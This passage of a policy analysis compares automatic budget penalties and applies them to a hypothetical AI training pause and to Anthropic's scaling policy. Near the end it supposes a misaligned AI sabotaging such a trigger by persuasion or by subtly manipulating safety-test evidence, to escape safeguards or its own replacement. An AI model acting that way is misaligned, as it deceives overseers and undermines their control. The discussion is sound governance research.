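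Louk and Gamage thought a default like this would be temporary unless Congress failed to negotiate an alternative. They were broadly right about discretionary spending, where members kept replacing the automatic limits with ones they preferred. The mandatory cuts, however, have lasted because Congress repeatedly negotiated deals that extended them. Extending the cuts was one of the few things the two parties could agree on.

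## Whether other automatic penalties have produced agreement

Congress had threatened itself with automatic cuts before 2011, and it has written several similar penalties since. These penalties differed in how soon they would take effect, whom they would hurt and whether anyone was prepared to carry them out. Comparing their results therefore helps in judging the rival explanations of the supercommittee's failure.

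### Gramm-Rudman-Hollings

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law of 1985, the model for the 2011 sequester, set a maximum deficit for each year. The limit started at $171.9 billion for fiscal 1986 and fell to zero by 1991. If the deficit forecast at the start of a fiscal year exceeded the limit, automatic cuts would remove the excess.

For 1986 the law capped the cuts at $11.7 billion, about a quarter of the amount by which the deficit was expected to exceed its target. Agencies coped with little disruption by postponing purchases, restricting travel and freezing hiring, according to the Government Accountability Office's *The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985* (1986). In July the Supreme Court struck down the procedure for ordering the cuts because it relied on an official whom Congress could remove. The cuts would have lapsed if Congress had done nothing, but ten days later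 both chambers voted to keep them. Legislators rarely vote to keep a penalty they could escape, though this one was small and less than three months of the fiscal year remained.

The Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act* shows that Congress was less willing to accept the larger cuts that followed. In August 1987 forecasters expected the 1988 deficit to exceed its limit by $45.4 billion. The next month Congress raised the limit by $36 billion and moved the date for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. President Ronald Reagan still had to order cuts in October, and the final figure was $20 billion. On 20 November his aides and congressional leaders agreed to save about $76 billion over two years, including $30 billion in 1988. Congress cancelled the automatic cuts in December, when it passed the laws carrying out the agreement.

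The negotiators replaced the automatic cuts with larger savings, as the threat was intended to make them do. But the stock market had crashed the day before Reagan's first order, which gave both parties another reason to show they could control the deficit.

The automatic cuts for 1990 started at $16.1 billion. In December 1989 Congress reduced them to $5.75 billion in a law that included other savings, and a rule about how to count those savings brought the figure down to $4.55 billion. On paper the package kept the deficit just under the $110 billion level that triggered cuts, but the actual deficit was $220.4 billion.

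The earlier law had no penalty for a wrong forecast, so an optimistic forecast was an easy way to avoid the cuts. In the three years when cuts took effect, the actual deficit exceeded its limit by an average of about $60 billion. In *The Problem and the Process Are Both Problems*, Joyce and Meyers blame the law's failure on accounting gimmicks and Congress's changes to the limits. The 2011 law based its cuts on how much the committee saved, whatever happened to the deficit, so an optimistic deficit forecast could not prevent them.

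### The budget agreement of 1990

In August 1990, the Congressional Budget Office's *Initial Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1991* (1990) projected a deficit of $165.2 billion against a limit of $64 billion, a gap too large to hide. Closing it would have taken about $101 billion in cuts, five times the largest previous sequestration order.

*Getting To Yes* (Riedl, 2019) describes the deal that followed. President George H. W. Bush gave up his campaign promise not to raise taxes. He threatened to let the government shut down on 1 October if there was no deal, and hoped an agreement would persuade the Federal Reserve to lower interest rates. The final law was supposed to save $495 billion over five years, including $158 billion from new taxes and $197 billion from defence, where the collapse of communism had made cuts easier. It also replaced the deficit limits with caps on annual spending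 and a rule that Congress must pay for new tax cuts and benefits.

A revolt by House Republicans had defeated the first version, so the negotiators added higher income-tax rates to win over more Democrats. This was possible because Democrats controlled both chambers, unlike in 2011.

Joyce and Meyers do not count 1990 as a success for forcing devices. They argue that politicians already wanted to reduce the deficit and adopted the new caps to hold each other to a bargain. They quote the Congressional Budget Office's 1993 conclusion that budget procedures are "much better at enforcing deficit reduction agreements than at forcing" them. That conclusion fits the caps, but the caps were part of a deal that negotiators reached while they faced $101 billion in automatic cuts. A threat of that size probably made some difference.

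### Riedl's comparison of 14 negotiations

Riedl's report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative research group, covers the 14 attempts at a deficit deal since 1983 that Riedl considers the largest. It is based on documents and on interviews with participants and experts. Six of the attempts resulted in a law.

Riedl checks each attempt for a penalty default, public support for cutting the deficit (with some common ground on how to do it), and healthy negotiations, in which the two sides trust each other and look for terms that both can call a victory. All five attempts with at least two of these three ingredients succeeded. Of the nine with one or none, only President Bill Clinton's 1993 budget became law, and it passed with no Republican votes.

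Riedl splits the events of 2011 into three attempts. The talks between Obama and Boehner failed with only a penalty, the threat of a debt default, to force agreement. The talks that produced the Budget Control Act had the same penalty and, in Riedl's judgement, mild public support for a smaller package. The supercommittee had only the threat of the sequester and received little public attention. Riedl writes that an October New York Times article, which quoted anonymous criticism of members, destroyed whatever trust was left.

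The report does not compare the ingredients with one another, but its classifications make that easy to do.

| Ingredient | Attempts with it that became law | Attempts without it that became law |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty default | 3 of 6 | 3 of 8 |
| Public support | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Healthy negotiations | 4 of 4 | 2 of 10 |

Penalty defaults made the least difference of the three factors. Healthy negotiations seem almost decisive, but it is hard to judge whether talks were healthy without knowing how they ended. For example, Riedl says members of a 1999 commission on Medicare generally got along and built trust, but classes their negotiations as unhealthy because most of the Democrats turned against the plan at the end.

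Which talks had a penalty is also open to dispute. Riedl says the 1985 talks had no penalty default, although the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law began as an amendment to a bill raising the debt limit. Counting 1985 as having a penalty changes the first row to 4 of 7 and 2 of 7, which more than doubles the difference. The list also leaves out the 1987 agreement and the tax deal of January 2013, both of which followed automatic penalties. The comparison cannot settle whether penalties work, because one or two decisions about what to count change it this much.

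### A deal on Social Security and a shutdown without one

The 1983 Social Security law is the closest example in Riedl's study to the bargain the supercommittee wanted. Social Security was due to run short of money that summer and would then have stopped paying full benefits. A bipartisan commission agreed on the size of the problem but not on a solution, so nine White House and congressional leaders worked one out in private. The final law was expected to save $165 billion over seven years, including about $88 billion from taxes and $39 billion from a six-month delay in raising benefits with inflation. Congress added a gradual increase in the retirement age from 65 to 67.

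Congress could have escaped this penalty too, by paying pensions out of general tax revenue. AARP wanted this, but the negotiators ignored it. The deadline was only months away, and pensioners would have noticed a smaller cheque much sooner than most voters noticed the sequester. Reagan and the Speaker of the House, Tip O'Neill, had also agreed privately not to attack the commission's recommendations. The negotiations had a close deadline, a visible penalty and leaders who trusted each other, and no one can tell from one case which of these were necessary for a deal.

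In 1995 and 1996 the penalty, a government shutdown, took effect but did not produce a deal. House and Senate Republicans tried to make Clinton accept their budget by letting the government shut down for five days in November and then for 21 days from mid-December. Voters sided with Clinton, and the Republicans reopened the government without a budget agreement. Public anger at the Republicans made the lack of a deal better for Clinton, so he had less reason to give way the longer the shutdown lasted.

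Riedl concludes that a penalty works only if at least one side would let it take effect rather than cancel it without getting anything in return. Congress has written several penalties that did not meet this condition.

### Medicare's cuts to doctors' fees

The 1997 budget deal included a formula, the sustainable growth rate, to control what Medicare spent on doctors. It set a target for total spending and reduced the fee for each service when spending exceeded the target. Congress let one cut take effect in 2002, then overrode the later ones until it repealed the formula in 2015. In 2010 it put off a cut five times. The law it passed on 30 November delayed the cut by one month at a cost of about $1 billion, judging by the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026).

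By then hardly anyone in Washington expected the cuts to happen. The Bowles-Simpson plan assumed that Congress would cancel them, and Republicans on the supercommittee wanted to cancel the next cut. Because the chance of escape, p, was close to 100 percent, the threat put almost no pressure on Congress to agree.

Medicare's formula for doctors' fees is an imperfect comparison because it was not designed to make the parties agree on anything in particular. But its deadlines were always close, often only weeks away, and it still failed. Neither party was prepared to let the fees fall, so neither could demand a concession for stopping the cuts.

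### Pay-as-you-go cuts that never happened

In 2010 Congress revived the rule that it must pay for new tax cuts and benefits. The Office of Management and Budget keeps a running total of how much new laws add to the deficit, averaged over five years and over ten. If either average shows a cost for the coming year when Congress finishes its annual session, the president must order cuts to mandatory programmes within 14 days to cover the larger of the two. For example, a law that adds $10 billion to deficits over five years and $40 billion over ten would add $2 billion a year to the five-year average and $4 billion a year to the ten-year average, so the cut would be $4 billion.

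No president has ever ordered such a cut, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress has exempted all or part of 82 laws from the scorecards and has passed five laws that erased the existing balances. Together these steps removed about $17 trillion from the ten-year scorecard between 2010 and 2025. The largest exemption, $3.9 trillion, was for the January 2013 law on the Bush tax cuts. That law also postponed the sequester.

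The tax and spending law that Republicans passed in July 2025 would have triggered by far the largest cut yet. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated in August that the president would have to cut $415 billion in fiscal 2026 unless Congress acted. Medicare could lose no more than 4 percent, or $45 billion, so the remaining $370 billion would have to come from other programmes, which did not have that much available to cut. CRFB's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* puts the final balance for the first year at $529 billion but the cuts it would have caused at no more than $200 billion.

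In November 2025, Congress reset both scorecards to zero in the spending law that ended that autumn's government shutdown. The Office of Management and Budget (2026) announced in January 2026 that no cut was needed, and its June scorecards still stood at zero.

Meyers (2025) argues in *Celebrating the Pyrite Anniversary of the Congressional Budget Act* that Gramm-Rudman-Hollings and the Budget Control Act both largely failed because Congress could cancel their penalties before they took effect. This explanation fits the pay-as-you-go cuts better than the sequester, which Congress allowed to begin.

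The sequester probably survived because the parties disagreed about how to avoid it. With the pay-as-you-go cuts, both parties could accept simply cancelling them. Democrats wanted to protect the benefit programmes that would have borne most of the cuts, and Republicans had just passed the law that would visibly have caused them. A penalty that everyone dislikes is therefore a poor threat if everyone also agrees on how to avoid it.

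### The 2018 committee on budget reform

In February 2018 Congress created a second joint committee, with sixteen members divided equally between the parties, to improve how Congress writes budgets. Party leaders included it in that month's budget deal partly to attract conservatives who disliked the deal's higher spending limits. The committee had until 30 November to propose a bill, but there was no automatic penalty if it failed.

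According to Joyce and Meyers, who followed the committee closely, its leaders kept the agenda small. Their main proposal was that Congress adopt an overall budget plan every two years while still passing spending bills every year. The final vote was seven to five in favour, with four members voting "present". It failed because approval required a majority of each party's members, and only two of the eight Democrats voted yes.

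The 2018 law did not guarantee a vote on the committee's bill. The Senate needed 60 votes to take up the bill and could then amend it, and some of the Democrats' objections came from the fear that McConnell would use this process to change it. The dispute suggests that the supercommittee's guaranteed vote addressed a real problem, even though Congress never used it.

Joyce and Meyers list the lack of a penalty among the reasons the 2018 committee failed, and add that most legislators already had what they wanted from the higher spending limits. But the supercommittee faced a large penalty and also failed. The two cases are too different to show what adding a penalty would have done, because the 2018 committee had an easier subject and a harder voting rule. It needed five members from each party, while the supercommittee needed only one member to cross party lines.

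### The 1 percent cut in the 2023 law

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 used a much smaller penalty to make Congress finish its annual spending bills for 2024 and 2025. If any part of the government was still running on temporary funding on 1 January, lower spending limits based on a 1 percent cut would replace the agreed ones. The government would not enforce the lower limits until 30 April. The original limits would return once Congress passed full-year funding for every part of the government, even after 30 April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fiscal Responsibility Act (FRA) in FY2025*.

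Congress missed the January date in both years but met the April one. By Meyers's account, it finished the 2024 bills on 23 March 2024, almost six months after the fiscal year began. For 2025, it passed a single law on 15 March that funded the whole government until the end of September (Congressional Research Service, *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025*, 2025). The Congressional Budget Office's *Final Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 2025* found that no cut was necessary.

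The penalty never took effect, but it may not be the reason Congress passed full-year funding. Temporary funding was about to run out in March of both years, and a shutdown was a nearer and larger threat than a 1 percent cut. The 2025 law mostly continued the previous year's spending, according to The Conference Board's *Inside Another Last Minute Deal to Fund the US Government*. Congress met the condition that year with the least demanding kind of full-year funding, which settled little.

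### Penalties aimed at legislators

Louk and Gamage object to using government shutdowns to force agreement because shutdowns hurt the public and leave the people responsible mostly untouched. The sequester has the same defect. If a penalty is necessary, they would prefer one that falls on legislators.

In the earlier example of party punishment, a member lost 13 by accepting a deal and 10 if the talks failed. A personal penalty of more than 3 for failure would change that member's mind without any further harm to the public.

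California's constitution stops legislators' pay and expenses if they have not passed a budget by 15 June, and New York has also withheld pay. Louk and Gamage doubt that this is enough to force agreement. Legislators in 18 states work part time for an average of about $16,000 a year, so most must have other income. In Congress, the median member of each party was worth close to $900,000 or more in 2010. Withholding pay would also hurt members without savings most, giving wealthier members an advantage in any standoff.

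Since 1959, Washington State has made it a misdemeanour for legislators to pass a budget late. They have done so three times, and nobody has been charged. The threat was severe, but someone had to decide to prosecute, and prosecuting an entire legislature was never very plausible.

Illinois legislators can pass a budget by a simple majority until the end of May, but from 1 June they need three-fifths. The rule is meant to hurry them, and it may work on a majority party that could pass a budget alone. But a minority with more than two-fifths of the votes can block a budget from 1 June, so it has a good reason to wait. Even with the rule, Illinois went without a full budget from July 2015 to July 2017, during a dispute between a Republican governor and a Democratic legislature.

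If West Virginia legislators have not passed a budget three days before the end of their 60-day session, the session is extended automatically, but they can work only on the budget. Louk and Gamage think this rule may be worth copying. It places almost no burden on the public and takes effect at once. It puts little pressure on members who have already passed the other bills they care about, or who would be happy to see the remaining bills fail.

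The California and West Virginia rules are harder to cancel than anything in the Budget Control Act because they are in the state constitutions, which legislators cannot change with an ordinary bill.

Congress has shown little enthusiasm for such rules. Members of the 2018 committee proposed punishing late budgets with extra attendance votes, cancelled recesses and a travel ban. At least half of the committee supported these ideas, but none won a majority in both parties.

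### Wisconsin and Rhode Island

Wisconsin and Rhode Island pass budgets with hardly any penalty for delay. When Wisconsin's legislature misses its 30 June deadline, the previous budget stays in force. Legislators often miss the deadline, but they have always passed a new budget eventually, with the longest delay lasting until 4 November in 1971. Rhode Island has had a similar rule since 1935. By 2014, when Louk and Gamage wrote, the state had been late only twice, in 1992 and 1993, by about two weeks each time.

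Officials in both states told researchers that the rule had not made legislators lazy. Wisconsin's budget director credited pressure from local governments and the public. Louk and Gamage take this as evidence that a legislature can do without a forcing device.

This is reasonable for an ordinary budget, which usually contains something for everyone. If a new budget is worth 2 to each bloc and the old one is worth 0, both blocs accept the new one without a penalty. The supercommittee, however, needed a deal that each party would count as a loss. The two states show that a mild default does little harm when the parties want to agree, but they provide almost no evidence about how to make parties accept a deal they dislike.

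### Comparing the penalties

The table compares these cases with the supercommittee. In every federal case, Congress could cancel the penalty by passing a law, so the cancellation column shows whether anyone was likely to object.

| Penalty | Who bears the cost | How soon | Does each bloc dislike it? | Who can cancel it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security shortfall, 1983 | Pensioners | Months | Yes | Congress; negotiators refused to | Taxes and benefit cuts |
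| Cuts for 1988 | Defence and domestic programmes | In force | Yes | Congress; leaders insisted on other savings | Larger savings over two years |
| Cuts for 1990 | Defence and domestic programmes | In force | Yes | Congress; leaders insisted on some other savings | Cuts reduced by almost three-quarters |
| Cuts for 1991 | Defence and domestic programmes | Weeks | Yes | Congress; Bush insisted on a deal | Taxes and spending cuts |
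| Shutdowns, 1995–96 | Federal workers and the public | In force | Clinton gained from it | Congress; Republicans held out, then gave way | No budget deal |
| Supercommittee, 2011 | Defence and domestic programmes | 13 months | Some Republicans preferred it to a tax increase | Congress; the parties disagreed on how | No deal |
| Doctors' fees, 2003–15 | Doctors and their patients | Weeks or months | Yes | Congress; few objected | Congress overrode the cuts |
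| 2018 committee | Nobody | Never | No penalty | Nothing to cancel | No agreement |
| 1 percent cut, 2024 and 2025 | All annual programmes | Weeks | Probably | Congress; never tested | Full-year funding in time |
| Pay-as-you-go cuts, 2025 | Medicare and other benefits | Weeks | Yes | Congress; few objected | Congress cancelled the cuts |
| Withheld pay, California | Legislators | Immediate | Depends on their wealth | Voters | Unclear |
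| Three-fifths rule, Illinois | The majority party | Immediate | The minority may gain | Voters | Two years without a full budget |
| Budget-only session, West Virginia | Legislators with other bills | Immediate | Probably | Voters | Unclear |
| Old budget continues, Wisconsin and Rhode Island | Anyone who wants new spending | Immediate | Mildly | The legislature | Budgets sometimes late, always passed |

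The penalties that came before large federal deals were all in force or only weeks or months away. This supports the view that the supercommittee's penalty was too distant. But a close deadline was not enough to produce a deal on doctors' fees or the pay-as-you-go cuts. In the successful cases, someone who could block cancellation of the penalty also insisted on other savings in return.

The three large deals also all date from before 1991. Riedl notes that most of the negotiations since 1998 have failed, and blames falling trust between the parties and a public that worries less about deficits. The penalties of the 1980s might have failed in 2011, and a close deadline might have made no difference to the supercommittee.

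A simple count of successes could also understate how much automatic penalties help. Congress tends to write them when it cannot agree, so they turn up in the hardest disputes and could have a poor record even if they help a good deal. A threat can also work so early that nobody thinks of it as a test. For fiscal 1987, Congress passed enough savings to keep the expected deficit $3 billion below the level that would have triggered cuts, but that year seldom comes up in arguments about whether Gramm-Rudman-Hollings worked.

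## What the case implies for forcing devices in an AI crisis

Suppose Congress passed a law requiring companies to stop training their most capable AI models unless the two parties agreed on safeguards by a set date. The supercommittee is only loose evidence of how that would go, because it was dividing up money. But the 2011 device had weaknesses that would be easy to look for in an AI version. The automatic cuts were distant and open to revision, some Republicans could tolerate them, and there may have been no large deal that both parties would have accepted.

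The case raises four questions about an AI trigger: whether each bloc dislikes what happens by default, how soon it would happen, who could cancel it, and whether there is a deal both sides could accept. Some existing commitments and laws give partial answers.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The AI company Anthropic adopted a trigger of its own in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI.

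By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or release a model that could do catastrophic damage without protections that kept the risk acceptable. One threshold, which triggered stricter security, was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote that if it could not provide that security for such a model, and a model in training looked at least as capable, "we will pause training until we have implemented" the stricter standard.

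Anthropic hoped the policy would be an internal "forcing function", and at first it seems to have worked as one. To meet the stricter standard, the company built filters that block dangerous chemical and biological content, and it turned on the new protections in May 2025. The judgment that the policy worked is the company's own, but it is plausible, since the company was able to do what the standard required at a reasonable cost.

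In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unilateral commitment. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry recommendations, the company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It still promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress, but only under certain conditions.

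| Anthropic's safeguards are not ready, and… | Commitment in May 2025 | Commitment in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| no rival is close | Pause training | Delay for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| every rival at that level has strong safeguards | Pause training | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| a close rival has weak safeguards | Pause training, though Anthropic might lower its own requirements | No commitment to delay |

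The last row describes the most dangerous kind of race, for which Anthropic no longer promises anything. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but it already had that freedom, and having it puts no pressure on anyone.

In the announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to act.
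- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might find the strictest protections impossible to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued in the policy itself that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

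According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new system allowed more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". This is Elster's image of precommitment, in which Ulysses has his crew tie him up. The old policy had never met Elster's standard, because Anthropic could loosen its own constraints. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could propose changes, and the board could approve them after consulting an outside trust. The same two executives could approve interim measures instead of a pause. A footnote allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections.

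According to Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outside observers think Anthropic broke its word, and some now put no weight on any AI company's safety commitments. "Broke" is debatable, because the company had always reserved the right to change its policy. But the critics are right that such a promise gives little protection. Anthropic kept it while the safeguards were affordable and withdrew it before reaching the levels where keeping it might have been very expensive. Congress did much the same in 1987 by raising its deficit limits before the largest automatic cuts were due.

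The new policy does make one kind of escape harder. If Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because rivals would create the danger anyway, the board and the trust must both approve its risk report. The company also publishes safety goals and grades its progress towards them. The only penalty for missing a goal is embarrassment, which may be enough for small tasks. Voters' blame was a similar penalty in 2011, and it led to little compromise.

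### A European deadline that moved

The European Union's AI Act places special requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, six days before the deadline, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products.

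The old deadline did force legislators to agree on something. The European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states had to finish it by August or let the original requirements apply. They took just over eight months, but on the high-risk requirements they mostly agreed to a delay. The deadline had not led policymakers to finish the standards, tools and guidelines that businesses would need in order to comply, and the law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the delay was meant to give them time to do so.

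The Omnibus also relaxed the requirements for some categories of business, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS says those bans took effect on 2 December 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) therefore warns companies not to treat the law as a broad pause on regulation.

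This is only a partial test of a forcing device, since the high-risk requirements were ordinary rules that weren't written to frighten negotiators. The closest budget parallel is Medicare's cuts to doctors' fees. The people who could postpone the date chose to do so, even though it was near and the consequences were real.

### Powers to stop a model in American bills

In November 2026 two House Democrats and one Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It includes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the Commerce Secretary would get this power almost immediately, while most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. The government's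 AI standards centre, CAISI, could also require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

As the sponsors and Hashim and colleagues describe the emergency power, an official would have to decide to use it, whereas a sequester starts unless someone stops it. Like Washington State's law against late budgets, the emergency power would be an empty threat if nobody was willing to enforce it. A Commerce Secretary who halted a leading company's model would face an angry industry and perhaps an angry president. But a willing Secretary could act without waiting for two parties to agree.

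Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closer to an automatic rule. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so a model would stay off the market if regulators could not decide. But the approval requirement would not stop a company from training the model. A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards.

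Deadlines in bills can also be much weaker than they look. A Senate bill from 2025, in the text on congress.wiki, gives the responsible Secretary 360 days to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight. The programme it creates would consider nationalisation. But Congress could ignore the recommendation, just as it could have ignored a plan from the supercommittee if the law had not guaranteed a vote.

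### Working through a pause trigger

Under the imagined law, if Congress has not agreed on safeguards by 1 June, training of the most capable models stops on that date and cannot resume until an agreement becomes law. The two sides in this example are an industry bloc and a safety bloc, and each can stop a bill.

The pause is a penalty for the industry bloc, but the safety bloc may prefer it to any law the industry bloc would accept. In a poll for Transformer, the publication that Hashim and colleagues write for, voters said they want the next president to support an AI slowdown, so legislators who let the pause happen might even be popular. Developers could also disagree among themselves, since a company that has fallen behind might welcome a rule that stops the leader.

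If the present situation, with no pause and no new safeguards, has a value of 0, the safeguards law is worth −6 to the industry bloc and the pause is worth −10, as in the base case for 2011. The safety bloc gains 3 from the law and 5 from the pause. The industry bloc accepts the law, but the safety bloc refuses it because it gains more from the pause.

That need not end the talks, because the industry bloc can offer a stronger law. Suppose each step that strengthens the law lowers its value to the industry bloc by 1 and raises its value to the safety bloc by 1. After three steps the law is worth −9 to the industry bloc and 6 to the safety bloc, and both prefer it to the pause. The threat has worked, and the law is much stronger than the one proposed at the start.

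If the pause is instead worth 8 to the safety bloc, the law would need to be five steps stronger. The industry bloc would then lose 11 under the law and would prefer the pause, so no version of the law satisfies both blocs.

If the pause is again worth 5 to the safety bloc, but everyone sees a 50 percent chance that Congress will cancel it without replacing it, failure is worth −5 to the industry bloc and 2.5 to the safety bloc. The safety bloc would now accept the original law, but the industry bloc would refuse it. Weakening the law does not help, because the industry bloc would need to save at least 1 and the safety bloc can give up only 0.5.

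| Case | Industry bloc: law | Industry bloc: failure | Safety bloc: law | Safety bloc: failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original law | −6 | −10 | 3 | 5 | Safety bloc refuses |
| Law three steps stronger | −9 | −10 | 6 | 5 | Both accept |
| Pause worth more to the safety bloc, law four steps stronger | −10 | −10 | 7 | 8 | Safety bloc refuses |
| Original law, 50% chance of cancellation | −6 | −5 | 3 | 2.5 | Industry bloc refuses |

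With these numbers, talks can succeed only if both sides put the chance of cancellation at 40 percent or less. A trigger in an ordinary law might not keep their estimates that low, because Congress could cancel the pause whenever both blocs agreed to, and the industry bloc could hope that an election would give it enough votes to do so alone. The industry bloc might also win narrow exemptions, as airline passengers did in 2013. If Congress let companies go on training models for the military or for medical research, many of the best-organised opponents of the pause would lose interest in a deal.

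A distant start date for the pause would repeat the supercommittee's mistake, but even a close one would give companies a reason to finish their largest training runs before it arrived. The law could prevent this by starting the pause at once and lifting it when the parties agreed. But votes for an immediate pause would be much harder to find than votes for a threat that most members expected never to be carried out.

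The hardest question is whether an acceptable deal exists. The supercommittee's members knew how to raise taxes and cut Medicare and only had to agree to do it, but some AI safeguards still have to be invented. A penalty can make companies spend more on research, as Anthropic's policy did, but cannot guarantee that the research will succeed by 1 June. Negotiators under that pressure might agree on safeguards that do not work.

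### Who gains from deadlock

Anyone who wants the talks to fail has an easier job than the people trying to reach a deal, because they only need to make the default tolerable to one bloc with a veto.

The version of the law that both blocs accept is only 1 point better for each than the pause. If the industry bloc comes to see a 15 percent chance that Congress will cancel the pause, it values failure at −8.5 and rejects the law, which it values at −9. With enough time, the negotiators could save this deal by weakening the law slightly. But once the industry bloc puts the chance above 20 percent, no version of the law is acceptable to both blocs, even though the safety bloc's views haven't changed.

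The 2011 talks suggest several ways to sabotage a forcing device. Someone could spread word that repeal is coming, leak an offer before the other side has considered it, or warn members that activists will punish them for compromising. None of this requires lying. John McCain, for example, was right that Congress could reverse the automatic cuts. Deliberate sabotage would also be hard to detect, because legislators undermined the threat in 2011 for ordinary political reasons, without outside help.

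A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could use the same methods if it were persuasive enough. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left persuasion out of its commitments because it thought the ability was too poorly understood. The 2026 policy covers a different danger, that AI systems inside a company could manipulate the training of their successors and "the evidence used to assess their safety".

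Manipulating evidence may be the easier way to cause deadlock. A model that helps run safety tests could do this without speaking to any legislators, by leaving the results just unclear enough for one bloc to believe that the danger was exaggerated and the pause would not last. This threat is hypothetical, but companies already use AI in safety research, and the results are often ambiguous.

How deadlock could benefit such a system depends on what happens by default when talks fail. If training continues, deadlock would help the system avoid new safeguards. If training pauses, deadlock could help it avoid replacement, because existing models would stay in use while companies could not train new ones. A pause trigger would therefore be safer if it also restricted the models that companies had already trained.

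Voting rules also matter. A party could block a plan on the supercommittee only if all six of its members opposed it, but on the 2018 budget committee, four of a party's eight members were enough. An outsider trying to cause deadlock would therefore have needed to influence fewer people in 2018.

### When the default is the safer outcome

The sequester's designers could risk automatic cuts they did not want because the country would survive them. An AI law built the same way might let existing limits on training expire unless the parties agreed on replacements, in the hope that the danger would frighten them into a deal. If they still failed to agree, the country would face that danger without the limits.

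The alternative is a default that its designers would find acceptable if no deal were reached. Wisconsin's old budget stays in force until legislators pass a new one, and the Pentagon's base closures go ahead unless Congress stops them. For AI, the equivalent is a pause that continues until the parties agree. It may put less pressure on them to reach a deal, but failing to reach one would matter less.

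Suppose that failure under the harmful default does 100 units of damage and that fear of it reduces the chance of failure to 40 percent. The expected loss is 0.4 × 100 = 40. If the parties fail 70 percent of the time under the pause, but the pause does only 10 units of damage, the expected loss is 0.7 × 10 = 7. To match that, the harmful default would have to produce a deal 93 percent of the time, and no penalty that Congress has written for itself has been that reliable.

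Someone who expects AI to cure diseases, or to decide a war, might instead put the loss from a pause at 60. The expected loss from the pause is then 42, slightly worse than the 40 from the harmful default. So the choice of default depends on how dangerous the technology is compared with the harm of waiting for it, which is the question that already divides the two blocs.

The pause also has to last. If there is a 50% chance that Congress cancels it and the full danger returns, the expected loss rises from 7 to 0.7 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100) = 38.5, which eliminates almost all of the advantage.

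Riedl concluded that a penalty works only if at least one side would let it take effect, and the sequester lasted partly because neither party would cancel it on the other's terms. The safety bloc prefers the pause and would have every reason to protect it in the same way. That support makes the pause a fairly durable fallback but a poor way to force a compromise, since the safety bloc is content to wait.

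### Speed, rivals and disputed evidence

The budget record is a poor guide to AI, partly because AI models change so quickly. Congress could take its time over the deficit because an extra year of borrowing made the problem only a little worse. But when Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models could help people make biological weapons, it noted that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act's 18 months "a very, very long wait". By then, negotiators could be arguing over safeguards for models that are no longer in use.

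Congress could also let the automatic cuts begin and repair some of the damage later, as it did in four budget deals. Nobody could do that after an engineered pandemic or after permanently losing control of an AI system. A mistaken pause would lose companies time and money and delay useful products for the public, but it would be easier to reverse because companies could start training again.

No foreign government could make Congress's problem worse during the sequester by refusing to cut its own budget. A national pause on AI training, however, would leave foreign developers free to continue. That would make the pause more painful for the industry bloc, which should make the bloc more eager for a deal. But it would also be the best argument for cancelling the pause, and the argument would grow stronger the longer the pause lasted.

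Companies or governments could respond by making their promises depend on one another, as Anthropic now does. This can fail even if everyone is sincere. Suppose two developers each promise to delay once they have strong evidence that the other has adequate safeguards. If neither can inspect the other's laboratory, neither gets that evidence, and neither delays. A treaty with the same condition would need inspections good enough to convince a suspicious rival, and one country that refused to join could give all the others a reason to leave.

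Negotiators in 2011 agreed on how to measure success. The Congressional Budget Office would estimate a bill's savings, and a formula would turn any shortfall into cuts. AI has no equivalent measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework because experts have no agreed way to test for loss of control or for AI that improves itself. The framework would leave CAISI to develop the tests later with the companies it would be testing.

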